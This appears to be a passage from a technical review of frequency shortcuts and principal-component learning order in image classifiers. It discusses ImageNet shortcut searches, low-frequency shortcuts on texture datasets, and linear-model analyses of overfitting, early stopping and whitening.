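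1. Divide the spectrum into 16 patches of 56 by 56 frequencies, and draw 500 random sets that each contain 60% of the patches. (Extra patches at shifted positions prevent the borders from mattering too much.)
2. For each set, filter a sample of training pictures so that only its frequencies remain, run the trained network on them, and record the loss separately for every class.
3. For each class, keep the few sets with the lowest loss.
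4. Draw new sets from inside the ones kept, again taking 60% but with smaller patches. The patch width falls to 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2, and the number of draws rises to 2,000 in the last round.
5. Take the single best set for each class, and measure the true positive rate on test pictures reduced to that set.

The search keeps 60% of the remaining frequencies in each of six rounds, which leaves $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the spectrum. It is faster than the 2023 method mainly because one filtered batch gives losses for all classes at once. On one graphics processor, the search took about 220 hours for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for the 2023 method.

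In the comparison on ImageNet-10, a true positive rate of at least 0.6 counts as a strong shortcut. In the ResNet-18, HFSS found six: airliner, Siamese cat, ox, frog, zebra and container ship. The 2023 method found two by the same rule, zebra and Siamese cat. Its own rule had also included container ship, which falls just short of 0.6. In a ResNet-50, HFSS found five and the 2023 method found one.

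The table also gives results on ImageNet-SCT, a set of drawings, paintings, toys and other depictions that the 2023 group made to test for shortcuts. It has a related class for each of the ten original classes, and a label counts as correct if it names the original class, so a horse should be labelled "zebra". All figures are true positive rates for the ResNet-18, in per cent.

| ImageNet-10 class | 2023 method's 5% | HFSS's 5% | Related class in ImageNet-SCT | Full pictures | HFSS's 5% |
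|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 8 | 88 | Military aircraft | 34 | 51 |
| Wagon | 0 | 0 | Car | 43 | 3 |
| Hummingbird | 40 | 52 | Lorikeet | 44 | 59 |
| Siamese cat | 80 | 98 | Tabby cat | 27 | 89 |
| Ox | 2 | 90 | Holstein cow | 33 | 46 |
| Golden retriever | 2 | 26 | Labrador | 39 | 27 |
| Frog | 14 | 78 | Tree frog | 40 | 87 |
| Zebra | 80 | 70 | Horse | 3 | 24 |
| Container ship | 54 | 76 | Fishing vessel | 43 | 54 |
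| Truck | 6 | 50 | Fire truck | 63 | 7 |

The HFSS criterion leaves out the false positive rate, which makes some of its results hard to interpret. If a filter caused the network to label every picture a Siamese cat, the true positive rate for Siamese cats would be 100% and the search would select that filter. In the 2023 experiments, a ResNet-18 trained partly on restyled pictures recognised 98% of Siamese cats from their dominant frequencies, but it also gave that label to 55% of the other pictures.

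The tabby cat result looks suspicious for the same reason. The ResNet-18 recognised 27% of the full pictures and 89% after the filter removed 95% of the frequencies. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Siamese cat shortcut is present in the new pictures. But if the network relied on the frequencies the filter kept, it should have recognised more of the full pictures, which contain them too. The filter may push the network towards answering "Siamese cat", and a count of false positives would settle this.

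### Shortcuts in full ImageNet

HFSS made it possible to repeat the search on networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows how many classes had a true positive rate above 0.6 when the search stopped at different shares of the spectrum. ViT-B is a vision transformer, and CCT is a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers.

| Network | 22% of frequencies | 13% | 8% | 5% |
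|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 516 | 276 | 61 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 339 | 110 | 18 |
| ViT-B | 720 | 491 | 149 | 30 |
| CCT | 820 | 636 | 336 | 88 |

At 5% of frequencies, the ResNet-18 had strong shortcuts for under 2% of the classes, compared with six of the ten classes on ImageNet-10. The 2023 paper had predicted that shortcuts would be more severe with more classes. The opposite result makes sense if a small set of frequencies can separate a cat from a ship more easily than from a hundred similar animals. A default answer is also much less likely to reach 60% when there are 1,000 labels. But the larger search was less thorough, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some strong shortcuts.

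At 22% of frequencies, the filtered pictures look much like the originals apart from some artefacts. A network that recognises them may be using the whole object, so the large numbers in the first column are weak evidence of shortcuts.

At a threshold of 0.9, the ResNet-18 had only one shortcut class left, "window screen". It recognised 66% of window screens in full pictures and 94% in filtered ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on the frequencies kept by the filter and has failed to learn other features of the class. The explanation may be simpler, because keeping only a few scattered frequencies can leave a regular mesh across any picture, which looks like a window screen.

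### When a shortcut flatters the network

Wang and colleagues compared classes with and without shortcuts on pictures from other sources. The shortcut classes did better on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, and on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects. They argue that these pictures preserve most of the original texture, so the shortcuts still work and the network appears to generalise well. The shortcut classes did worse on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. The two groups were close on sketches.

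The selected classes could do well on photographs because they are easy to recognise, rather than because of shortcuts. An easy class will tend to do well in full pictures, in noisy pictures and in pictures reduced to 5% of their frequencies, so choosing classes by the last test also selects easy ones. Easiness cannot explain the reversal on ImageNet-R, where easy classes should again have had an advantage, so the reversal is the stronger evidence that shortcuts matter.

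The ten-class results show the same pattern. The six classes with strong HFSS shortcuts average 93% on ordinary test pictures, and the other four average 90%. On the related ImageNet-SCT classes, the six average 30% and the other four 47%. Horses lower the 30% average a lot, but without them it is still only 35%.

Shortcuts may not always be harmful. CCT had the most shortcut classes of the four networks, yet its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 57.7%, against 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that relying on a few frequencies can help as long as the network also learns other features. But classifying a picture with 95% of its frequencies missing also tests robustness, so CCT may have more "shortcuts" because it copes better with damaged pictures of every kind.

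The claim that shortcuts transfer between networks has a similar problem. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested a ViT-B on the frequencies they had selected for the ResNet-18 trained partly on restyled pictures. The ViT-B recognised 92% of container ships, which they count as a shared shortcut, but the ResNet-18 had recognised only 6% from the same frequencies. The ViT-B was evidently using information that the ResNet-18 could not use without the other frequencies, so it had not picked up the ResNet-18's shortcut.

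### Shortcuts in the coarse components

A frequency shortcut can consist of low frequencies as well as the high ones that make up fine texture. In 2023, Wang and colleagues also made four artificial datasets of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. In each dataset, one class contained waves from only a single band, and that band was different for each dataset. The ResNet-18 learned this class first every time, even when the band was the highest. The shortcut therefore depends on which frequencies distinguish the classes in the training data.

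In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for coarse shortcuts in tasks where the label depends mainly on texture. They used pictures of bowel tissue under a microscope (SP-Colorectal, 14 classes), fabrics (TextileNet, 27 classes) and ground surfaces such as soil and gravel (GTOS, 40 classes), with CIFAR-10 for comparison. They trained two CNNs (ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V3) and two vision transformers (ViT-Small and ViT-Tiny).

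They arranged the frequencies of each picture in a square grid, with the coarsest in one corner. The first diagonal holds only the average brightness of each colour channel, the second holds the slowest gradients across and down the picture, and later ones hold finer detail. To measure reliance, they removed one diagonal at a time at test time. On the texture tasks, most of the accuracy depended on a few of the lowest diagonals, whereas on CIFAR-10 it depended on about 22.

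They then removed the lowest diagonals from both the training and test pictures. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose by up to 10% (8% in the first version of the paper, from June 2026). On CIFAR-10, accuracy did not rise, and it fell sharply once they removed more than six diagonals. Removing the finest components instead made little difference to any texture task until they had removed most of the spectrum.

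For ResNet-50 on GTOS, accuracy averaged over six training settings with the same optimiser was 69.0% on full pictures, 76.0% without the first diagonal and 76.8% without the first four, the best average. About nine tenths of the gain came from removing the first diagonal, which holds average brightness and colour. These can vary with the weather and the camera while the ground stays the same, so they are a plausible source of errors. The gain was similar with another optimiser, and in all 12 settings accuracy was higher than on full pictures at every cutoff from one to eight diagonals.

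The transformers were less consistent. Removing coarse components lowered both models' accuracy on TextileNet, where the pictures show people wearing the fabrics against varied backgrounds. Şirin and colleagues suggest that transformers depend more on coarse components and that these pictures contain more misleading ones. For ViT-Small on GTOS, they report a gain in every training setting, but in one setting only two of the eight cutoffs gave higher accuracy than the full pictures.

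These gains are on ordinary test pictures, so they are relevant to overfitting. A network that does better on new pictures after losing its coarse components must have learned something from them, or because of them, that did not carry over. Overfitting therefore need not come from fine detail. Removing the coarse components may also help by making the fine ones stronger, because Şirin and colleagues rescaled each filtered dataset by its own standard deviation, which is smaller once the strongest components are gone. Keeping the coarse components but weakening them would show how much of the gain comes from this amplification.

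### Fog, blur and large pretrained networks

Fog, a mainly low-frequency corruption, reduced the accuracy of networks trained on full texture pictures by up to 70%. Removing the coarse components improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. Better features cannot account for all of this gain, because Şirin and colleagues filtered the pictures after adding the fog, which removed much of it before the pictures reached the network.

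The filtered networks also depended more on fine components, which made them more vulnerable to damage to those components. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy rose, stayed level or fell depending on the dataset, much like the trade-offs between corruption types in the noise experiments. Elastic distortion, which disturbs both coarse and fine components, also gave mixed results.

The approach also worked in some cases where the training and test images came from different sources and were not artificially corrupted. On NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings, removing coarse components helped a ResNet-50 in all nine combinations of training and test settings. The approach raised accuracy by up to 25% when a ResNet-50 trained to detect AI-generated pictures from Midjourney was tested on pictures from Glide, another image generator.

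Large-scale pretraining helped only some networks. Şirin and colleagues froze several pretrained networks and trained a linear classifier on top. On GTOS, removing coarse components raised the accuracy of DINOv2 (86 million parameters) by up to 1.5% on ordinary images and 4% on corrupted ones. CLIP lost accuracy, apparently because it relied on those components. The much larger DINOv3 (840 million parameters) showed no strong dependence on the lowest frequencies, but it differs from DINOv2 in more than size, so this comparison does not establish that size was the reason.

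On the bowel tissue pictures, a ResNet-50 with only 25 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 84% on full pictures and 88% without the coarse components. CONCH, a pathology network with 307 million parameters, reached 82%, and Hibou-L, another large pathology network, reached 90%.

### Shortcut or legitimate cue?

A set of frequencies can be sufficient to identify a class without being an undesirable shortcut. Zebra images in ImageNet-10, for example, have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, presumably because of the animals' stripes. People also use stripes to tell zebras from horses, so it seems reasonable for a network to use them too.

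Wang and colleagues attribute the ResNet-18's failure on horses to the zebra shortcut. The network labelled only 3% of horses "zebra", which counted as the correct answer. Their results for five other networks make this explanation doubtful. Those networks recognised only 6% to 26% of zebras from the selected frequencies alone, so the measured shortcut was much weaker, yet they still labelled at most 6% of horses correctly. A horse has no stripes, and the ten possible labels include "ox", so the failure may mostly reflect an odd choice of test.

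Their picture of a person in zebra-patterned clothes is more convincing. The network labelled it "zebra" with high confidence, although people would agree that it contains no zebra. This is only one picture, but an experimenter could test the idea systematically by transplanting the selected frequencies of one class into pictures of other classes and counting how often the label changes. Repeating this with random sets of frequencies of the same size would show how many of those changes come from damage to the picture alone.

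The reverse test, removing the selected frequencies and keeping the rest, would show whether the network has other sufficient cues. It probably does in some cases. When Wang and colleagues ran HFSS five times on CIFAR-10, the frequencies selected for "airplane" differed between runs. The filtered pictures all showed similar stripes, but in different directions.

In the October 2026 revision, Şirin and colleagues count a coarse component as a shortcut only if removing it from the training and test pictures and retraining raises ordinary accuracy. A component that meets this criterion is clearly doing harm. But the criterion excludes cues that help on ordinary test pictures and fail elsewhere, which are what most researchers mean by shortcuts.

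Their results on satellite pictures (EuroSAT) and galaxies (GalaxyMNIST) fall into this gap. Removing coarse components lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1% and raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by up to 3% to 7%. In EuroSAT, the network depended heavily on average brightness, which is a reasonable cue for telling forest from sea when every picture comes from the same satellite in clear weather, but unreliable when some pictures are hazy.

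## What linear models predict about fine components and overfitting

If coarse components can cause overfitting as well as fine ones, it helps to know how much each component adds to the train-test gap. Linear regression is simple enough that one can calculate this.

### Counting fitted components

Suppose each of $n$ training pictures has a numerical label $y_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the true value and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with variance $s^2$. Principal component regression measures the strength of the first $k$ components in every picture and finds the weights that predict the labels with the smallest squared error. The predictions are $\hat y=Hy$, where the matrix $H$ projects the list of labels onto the $k$-dimensional space spanned by the component strengths.

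Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, review the classical way to compute the gap, which tests the model on the same pictures with fresh label noise. Let $B=\lVert(I-H)\mu\rVert^2/n$ be the part of the true values that the $k$ components cannot express. Fitting $k$ weights absorbs $k$ of the $n$ dimensions of the training noise, so the training error is lower than $B+s^2$ by $ks^2/n$. On fresh labels the absorbed noise is simply wrong, and it raises the error by the same amount:

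$$E_{\text{train}}=B+s^2-\frac{ks^2}{n},\qquad E_{\text{test}}=B+s^2+\frac{ks^2}{n}$$

$$E_{\text{test}}-E_{\text{train}}=\frac{2ks^2}{n}$$

With 1,000 pictures, noise of variance 1 and nothing lost to $B$, the errors are as follows.

| Components fitted | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.0 |

The formula does not include the variance of the components. If a component were ten times weaker, the regression would give it a weight ten times larger and make exactly the same predictions. The gap therefore depends on how many components the regression fits, and a coarse component adds as much to it as a fine one.

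Fine components are a worse bargain only because each brings less signal. Let component $j$ have variance $\lambda_j$ and true weight $\theta_j$. Adding it to the regression lowers $B$ by $\lambda_j\theta_j^2$ and raises the test error by $s^2/n$, so it is worth adding if

$$\lambda_j\theta_j^2>\frac{s^2}{n}$$

For example, suppose the first component has variance 1, the variances fall as $j^{-1.34}$ (the rate estimated earlier for CIFAR-10), every true weight is 0.5, and $s^2=1$. Then the first 61 components are worth fitting with 1,000 training pictures, and the first 343 with 10,000. Whether a component is too fine to be useful depends on the size of the training set as well as on the pictures.

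Equal true weights are a convenient assumption. Hacohen and Weinshall observe that the best linear weights are often larger for the lower-ranked components, and the signal then falls more slowly than the variance. *Sketching for Principal Component Regression* (2018) bounds the excess error from keeping only the first $k$ components, in a compressed version of principal component regression, by $ks^2/n$ plus a term proportional to $\lambda_{k+1}$, the variance of the first component left out. If the weights are not too large, dropping components with very little variance therefore adds little error.

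### New pictures instead of new labels

A real test set contains new pictures, and this makes the gap larger. For normally distributed inputs, Luan and colleagues find that the part of the gap due to label noise becomes, on average,

$$\frac{ks^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{n}{n-k-1}\right)$$

With 1,000 pictures and $s^2=1$, this is 0.103 for 50 components, 1.5 for 500 and about 10 for 900. The fixed-picture formula gives 0.1, 1.0 and 1.8. The two agree while components are few and separate as $k$ approaches $n$, because nearly as many weights as pictures leaves some combinations of weights almost undetermined. (The formula applies to components chosen without looking at the training pictures. It is an approximation when PCA on those same pictures supplies them.)

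Once $k$ reaches $n$, the regression can fit every training label exactly, so adding more components leaves the training error at zero and the fixed-picture gap at $2s^2$. The error on new pictures still changes. If all inputs have equal variance and the regression picks the smallest weights that fit the data, the noise part of the gap with 1,000 training pictures falls from about 11 with 1,100 components to about 1.5 with 3,072. It falls because the extra components spread the fitted noise over more weights, which makes each weight smaller.

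*On the number of variables to use in principal component regression* (2019) describes two cases where using every component gives a lower error than the best truncation. The lesson about counting therefore holds only when pictures clearly outnumber components. They do for a linear model on CIFAR-10 pixels, which has 50,000 training pictures and 3,072 components. Deep networks usually have far more weights than training pictures, so for them the count is at best a guide.

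### Why gradient descent fits coarse components first

Ordinary regression solves for the best weights directly, whereas gradient descent approaches them in small steps and reaches some much sooner than others. In principal-component coordinates, let $w_j$ be the weights on component $j$, one for each class. For a one-layer linear model with squared error, the gradient along component $j$ is $d_j(w_j-w_j^{\text{opt}})$, where $w_j^{\text{opt}}$ contains the best weights and $d_j$ is the component's singular value in $XX^\top$, the matrix of summed products of pixel values. For centred pictures, $d_j$ is the component's variance times the number of pictures, $n$.

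A step of size $m$ therefore leaves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance:

$$w_j(t+1)-w_j^{\text{opt}}=(1-m\,d_j)\left(w_j(t)-w_j^{\text{opt}}\right)$$

Hacohen and Weinshall proved that a deep linear network, a stack of $L$ layers with no nonlinear steps between them, behaves in nearly the same way early in training. If its hidden layers are wide, the product of the other layers hardly alters the gradient that reaches any one layer. Each of the $L$ layers then contributes about one copy of the same update, and the network learns $L$ times as fast:

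$$w_j(t+1)\approx a_j^{\,t}\,w_j(0)+(1-a_j^{\,t})\,w_j^{\text{opt}},\qquad a_j=1-m\,d_jL$$

The influence of the random starting weight shrinks by the factor $a_j$ at every step. Components with more variance have a smaller $a_j$, so this influence fades faster for them, which is the PC-bias. The theorem's step count differs by one from the single-layer recursion, but this makes no practical difference when steps are small.

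For example, a coarse component might have $a=0.9$ and a fine one $a=0.999$. After 100 steps, $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003, so the coarse weight is almost at its best value. For the fine component, $0.999^{100}$ is about 0.905, so its weight has moved less than 10% of the way. Covering 90% of the distance takes 22 steps for the coarse component and about 2,300 for the fine one. The fine component has a hundredth of the coarse one's variance. Under the power law for CIFAR-10, variance falls to a hundredth of the 1st component's by roughly the 31st, so most components are learned even more slowly.

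The labels determine $w_j^{\text{opt}}$ but do not affect $a_j$. Gradient descent therefore fits a strong component early even if it is unrelated to the class, along with any chance correlation between that component and the training labels. A bright background could cause overfitting in this way before the network has learned much fine detail.

The theorem holds in the limit where every hidden layer is very wide and steps are small enough that terms in $m^2$ are negligible. It also requires squared error and starting weights of a suitable size. The approximation errors grow during training, so for any fixed network the formula eventually stops applying, possibly before training has finished. A second theorem covers a longer period, and the speed still depends on $d_j$, although the expression is more complicated.

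For nonlinear networks, Hacohen and Weinshall's proof covers only the start of training in a two-layer network with two classes, where only the first layer learns and every input is exactly as likely as its negative. Photographs do not have that symmetry, so Hacohen and Weinshall also measured PC-bias in ordinary convolutional networks, where they found it mainly early in training. In infinitely wide linear networks, PC-bias implies spectral bias, the tendency to fit smooth functions first, but this link depends on the network being linear.

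### Early stopping as a smaller component count

Stopping training early leaves the slow components partly fitted, so the count of fitted components need not be a whole number. The classical gap formula extends to any method whose predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels. One replaces $k$ with the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which for gradient descent on a linear model is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\sum_j\left(1-a_j^{\,t}\right)$$

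The fixed-picture gap is then $2k_{\text{eff}}s^2/n$. In the example with two components, $k_{\text{eff}}$ rises from about 1.1 after 100 steps to 2 after 10,000, so the gap nearly doubles. The random starting weights do not affect the gap because they are independent of the labels and so raise training and test error equally.

Under the power law for CIFAR-10, training for ten times as many steps makes the effective number of components roughly five times as large, until most components are fitted. Longer training therefore widens the gap in a linear model even when the pictures and the model stay the same.

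A shorter run is better only if the late components bring too little signal to pay for their noise. If component $j$ carries signal $S_j=\lambda_j\theta_j^2$, the fraction of its best weight that minimises the expected test error is

$$f_j=\frac{S_j}{S_j+s^2/n}$$

Gradient descent fits a fraction of each component that depends on the component's variance and the number of steps. If signal and variance fall together across components, a single stopping time can bring all the fractions close to their ideal values. If a low-variance component holds most of the label information, stopping early discards that information and keeps noise from the high-variance components.

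Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared early stopping with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. In the limit of small step sizes, training for time $t$ fits a fraction $1-e^{-t\lambda}$ of a component with variance $\lambda$. Ridge regression with penalty $1/t$ fits the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+1/t)$. For a weak component with $t\lambda=0.1$, these fractions are 9.5% and 9.1%. Ali et al. proved that the expected error in the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty $1/t$.

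Their formulas also show why overfitted fine components can be dangerous even when the train-test gap is small. After full training, label noise causes an error in each component's weight with variance $s^2/(n\lambda)$, which is large when $\lambda$ is small. On ordinary pictures, a fine component is so weak that this error adds only $s^2/n$ to the variance of the predictions, the same as for a coarse component.

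A corruption that strengthens the component upsets this balance. With 1,000 pictures and $s^2=1$, a component of variance 1 has a weight error of variance 0.001, and one of variance 0.0001 has a weight error of variance 10. If noise in the test pictures adds 0.01 to the variance of both components, the fitted label noise adds 0.00001 to the test error through the coarse component and 0.1 through the fine one. If training had stopped when the fine component was 9.5% fitted, that component would have added only about 0.0009. Fine components that contribute very little to the train-test gap can therefore contribute a great deal to the distribution-shift gap.

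### Whitening removes the order

Whitening gives every component equal variance, so gradient descent fits them all at the same speed. If whitening gives both components in the earlier example $a=0.9$, their effective number after 100 steps is 2. Whitening raises the effective number much more when there are thousands of components. Once training has fitted the tenth component of CIFAR-10 to 95%, the power law gives an effective number of about 70 on the original pictures. On whitened pictures it is about 2,900, because all 3,072 components have reached 95%.

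Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) give this explanation for linear models in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. They add that when there are more images than dimensions, whitening changes how training reaches the final predictions but not the predictions themselves, so the harm arises when training stops early.

They also proved a more general result for networks with a fully connected first layer, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all pixel values. Let $X$ hold one training picture per column, let $W$ be the first-layer weights, and let $Z=WX$ be that layer's output. Gradient descent changes $W$ by some matrix $G$ times $X^\top$, so with step size $m$ the output changes as

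$$Z_{t+1}=Z_t-m\,G_t\,X^\top X$$

The later layers receive only $Z$, so provided the starting weights favour no direction in pixel space, the pictures can influence training only through $X^\top X$, the table of dot products between pairs of pictures. A dot product measures how much two pictures overlap, and what a network learns from one picture of a frog can affect its answer on another only through such overlaps.

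If there are no more pictures than pixel values, whitening turns this table into the identity matrix, so every picture has zero overlap with every other. When the whitening calculation includes the test pictures, training cannot improve the network's answers on them, and accuracy should be at chance. Whitening based on the training pictures alone leaves some overlap with new pictures, so the network can still interpolate between training examples.

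Experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed with the predictions. Linear models and three-layer perceptrons scored at chance after full whitening when the dataset had fewer images than dimensions, and they always did worse on whitened data than on the original. For the perceptrons, a 20% difference in test accuracy remained even with about ten times as many images as dimensions. Wadia and colleagues trained the perceptrons to the same training accuracy, so this was also a difference in the train-test gap.

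The amount of information lost probably doesn't explain that last result. By their theorem, with $n=10d$ pictures of $d$ pixel values each, the count of numbers that can influence the network falls from about $9.5d^2$ to $9d^2$, a loss of only about 5%. The change in learning order seems a better explanation, since whitening lets weak components influence learning alongside strong ones from the first step. But the argument about order comes from linear models, and the experiment did not separate the effect of learning order from that of lost information.

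A wide residual network also did worse on whitened CIFAR-10, although its convolutional first layer does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. It recovered at smaller dataset sizes than the theory suggests, perhaps because convolution builds in some information about how neighbouring pixels are related.

Partially equalising the speeds can still help. Second-order optimisers use the curvature of the loss to speed up slow directions. In a linear model, the purest form, Newton's method, gives the same predictions as gradient descent on whitened data. Wadia and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,240 CIFAR-10 pictures with a blend of a second-order method and ordinary gradient descent. At an intermediate setting, the test loss was lower than with gradient descent alone. They suggest that the blend helped by discarding differences in strength among the leading directions.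 These directions belong to the network's curvature, so the result does not show which image components should be weaker, but it does count against a simple rule that the strongest directions should always be learned first.

### Dropping features by signal instead of variance

PCA ranks components without using the labels. *Data coarse graining can improve model performance* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) studies the effect of removing features according to how much they contribute to the label. "Coarse graining" here means discarding features before training. The model is ridge regression on normally distributed features of equal variance, as in whitened data, so variance does not distinguish coarse features from fine ones.

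In their paper, a "high-pass" scheme keeps the features with high signal and drops those with low signal, whereas a high-pass image filter keeps fine detail, whatever its signal. If the coarse components of a dataset hold most of the label information, their "high-pass" scheme corresponds to a low-pass image filter.

The model has a formula for the expected error, in units of the noise variance. One setting has 900 features, 1,200 samples, true weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a signal four times as strong as the noise. For this setting, the formula gives the following errors, where 4 is the error from always predicting the average.

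| Features removed | No regularization | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 1.15 |
| Weakest 30% | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Random 30% | 3.63 | 2.26 |
| Strongest 30% | 6.64 | 3.50 |

The weakest 30% of the features hold only 2.7% of the signal, so removing them loses little and avoids fitting 270 noisy weights. Most of the benefit in the middle column arises because the model otherwise has too many weights for the data, a problem that a good ridge penalty largely fixes. Even with the best penalty, removing the weakest features still lowers the error by about a fifth. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of coarse graining is separate from the surge in error when the number of weights approaches the number of samples.

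The remaining benefit depends on information that ridge regression does not use. When all features have equal variance, ridge regression's single penalty shrinks useful and useless weights by the same proportion, whereas the scheme removes features in order of their true weights. In practice, an experimenter would have to estimate that order from noisy labels and would sometimes remove the wrong features. Someone who knew the sizes of the true weights could instead give each feature its own penalty, and would then gain nothing by dropping any.

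The model therefore gives little reason to filter fine detail out of images in general. Low-pass filtering removes components by spatial frequency, so it can reduce overfitting only where the high-frequency components carry little signal. That was apparently not the case on the texture datasets of Şirin and colleagues, since removing the coarsest components helped.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose applying similar ideas to the inside of neural networks. They draw on renormalization, a set of methods in physics for averaging out a system's fine detail and working out how the rest of the description must change. They plan to find the scales at which a network organises its features, then develop guarantees, or at least diagnostic tests, for when an analyst can safely ignore finer structure. They note that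 PCA and other analysis tools impose their own cutoff, which ought to match the finest scale at which the network has learned something. They don't claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict physical sense, and they have not yet produced such a guarantee. The linear results suggest one difficulty, since a cutoff based on variance can remove directions that matter for the label.

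## Fine components during training and the train-test gap

In a linear model, gradient descent fits the coarse components first, and each fully fitted component adds the same amount to the train-test gap. A convolutional network may behave differently, because it can respond to combinations of components and usually has enough weights to fit every training picture. Hacohen and Weinshall and, separately, Haohan Wang and colleagues, who found the 600 CIFAR-10 pictures discussed earlier, tracked such networks through training.

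### Testing on a few components at a time

Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 copies of a small CNN, a stripped-down VGG with eight convolutional layers. The data were five kinds of small mammal from CIFAR-100, with only 2,500 training pictures and 500 test pictures. At successive points in training, they tested the networks on test pictures reduced to the first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components.

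With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few epochs (passes through the training set) and then fell. With 100 or 1,000, it kept rising, and rose for longer with 1,000. Ten copies of VGG-19, a larger standard network, gave similar results on CIFAR-10. Hacohen and Weinshall conclude that networks rely most heavily on the top components early in training and later learn from others.

The curves can fall even if the networks haven't forgotten anything. A network that has learned to combine coarse and fine evidence will make more mistakes when the fine evidence is missing, even if it still responds to the coarse evidence as it did before.

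The rising curves are more relevant to overfitting. By the power law estimated earlier for CIFAR-10, components 101 to 1,000 hold about 10% of the variance. The networks learned more than noise from these components, because accuracy on new pictures kept improving after the 100-component curve had levelled off.

The very finest components seem to have played almost no part. Hacohen and Weinshall approximated each network by a linear one, ignoring its nonlinear steps, and tracked the weight on each component during training. For a large fraction of the finest components, the weights hardly changed. The approximation is crude, but if it is roughly right, an ordinary network cannot be storing many memorised labels in those components, because doing so would change their weights.

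The CNNs tended to learn a cat or dog picture from CIFAR-10 later if a linear classifier needed more of the top components to label it correctly. The smallest number of components needed had a correlation of −0.93 with a score for early learning.

Whitening removes the differences in variance between components, so it should disrupt this order if variance produces it. Two groups of VGG-19 networks normally learn CIFAR-10 pictures in much the same order. Whitening reduced this agreement only moderately over the whole dataset but halved it for the fifth of the pictures that the networks learned fastest. Variance thus seems to matter most early in training. Overfitting usually develops later, and Hacohen and Weinshall suggest that spectral bias may matter more by then.

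### Amplified components and early stopping

If the lowest components are mostly noise and networks learn them last, stopping early should keep the noise out. To test this, Hacohen and Weinshall amplified either the top or the bottom 1.5% of components tenfold in the training pictures and tracked accuracy on the original test pictures. Early stopping helped much more when they had amplified the bottom components, both in the CNN and in a linear version of it. (The main text gives ten networks and CIFAR-10, while an appendix gives 100 networks and the small mammals, so the size of the experiment is unclear.)

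After amplifying components, they rescaled the pictures so that every colour channel again had a variance of 1. Strengthening the top components therefore weakens all the others, which changes the experiment considerably. The table shows the approximate shares of variance, based on the same power law for CIFAR-10.

| Training pictures | Top 46 components | Middle 2,980 | Bottom 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
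| Original | 82% | 18% | 0.03% |
| Top amplified | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| Bottom amplified | 80% | 17% | 2.9% |

When the top components are amplified, the middle components have about 82 times less variance than before, so a linear model would learn them about 82 times more slowly. The networks had little opportunity to overfit fine detail or to learn anything useful from it.

Amplifying the bottom gives each of the 46 weakest components 100 times its usual variance, roughly the variance of the 100th component. The real spectrum probably falls faster at the end. If the eigenvalues span a factor of a million, the amplified components would instead match about the 1,000th. The networks could then learn from components they would otherwise hardly have used. The result therefore shows what the finest components do once they are strong enough for the networks to learn from, but it gives little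 evidence of their effect in ordinary pictures.

The amplification test also doesn't measure the train-test gap directly, because it tracks only test accuracy over time. As an invented example, suppose one network's test accuracy peaks at 70% and ends at 65%, while another's levels off at 65%. Early stopping gains 5 points for the first network and nothing for the second. If both end with 100% training accuracy, both have a final gap of 35 points.

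Another problem is that the test pictures were not amplified. If a network relies on the amplified components, those components are ten times weaker in testing than in training, relative to the rest of the picture. Its accuracy could fall for that reason even if everything it learned from them also held for new pictures. Testing on amplified pictures as well would show how much of the late decline is overfitting and how much is distribution shift.

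### Why random labels take longer to learn

Shuffling the labels of the training pictures removes any real connection between picture and class, so a network can reach high training accuracy only by memorising. Networks can do this, but it takes them longer than learning the true labels. Hacohen and Weinshall attribute the delay to the components that the labels depend on.

Their argument is easiest to follow in a linear model that starts with all weights at zero. Let $c_j$ be the share of the fittable part of the labels that lies along component $j$. With $a_j$ as before, the factor by which each step shrinks the distance to the best weight, the share still unfitted after $t$ steps is

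$$\sum_j c_j\,a_j^{2t}$$

The square appears because the error is squared. The example again has a coarse component with $a=0.9$ and a fine one with $a=0.999$. True labels might lie 90% along the coarse component, since broad patches of colour and light help predict the class. Random labels are unrelated to the image, so on average they split evenly between the two components. After 100 steps, 8% of the true labels' fittable part remains unfitted, compared with 41% for the random labels. If whitening gives both components $a=0.9$, almost nothing remains unfitted for either set of labels.

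Ten two-layer linear networks trained on cats and dogs converged more slowly with shuffled labels than with true labels, and the difference disappeared after whitening. In linear networks, then, random labels are slower to learn only because fitting them depends more on weak components.

For nonlinear networks, Hacohen and Weinshall made datasets in which they controlled which principal components carried the label information. They reduced the pictures of two classes to their first 10, 50 or 500 components and found the best linear boundary between the classes. They then switched the label of every picture on the wrong side, so that the boundary separated the classes perfectly. They repeated this starting from shuffled labels. With 500 components, the new labels had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ones when the starting labels were true and 0.06 when they were shuffled.

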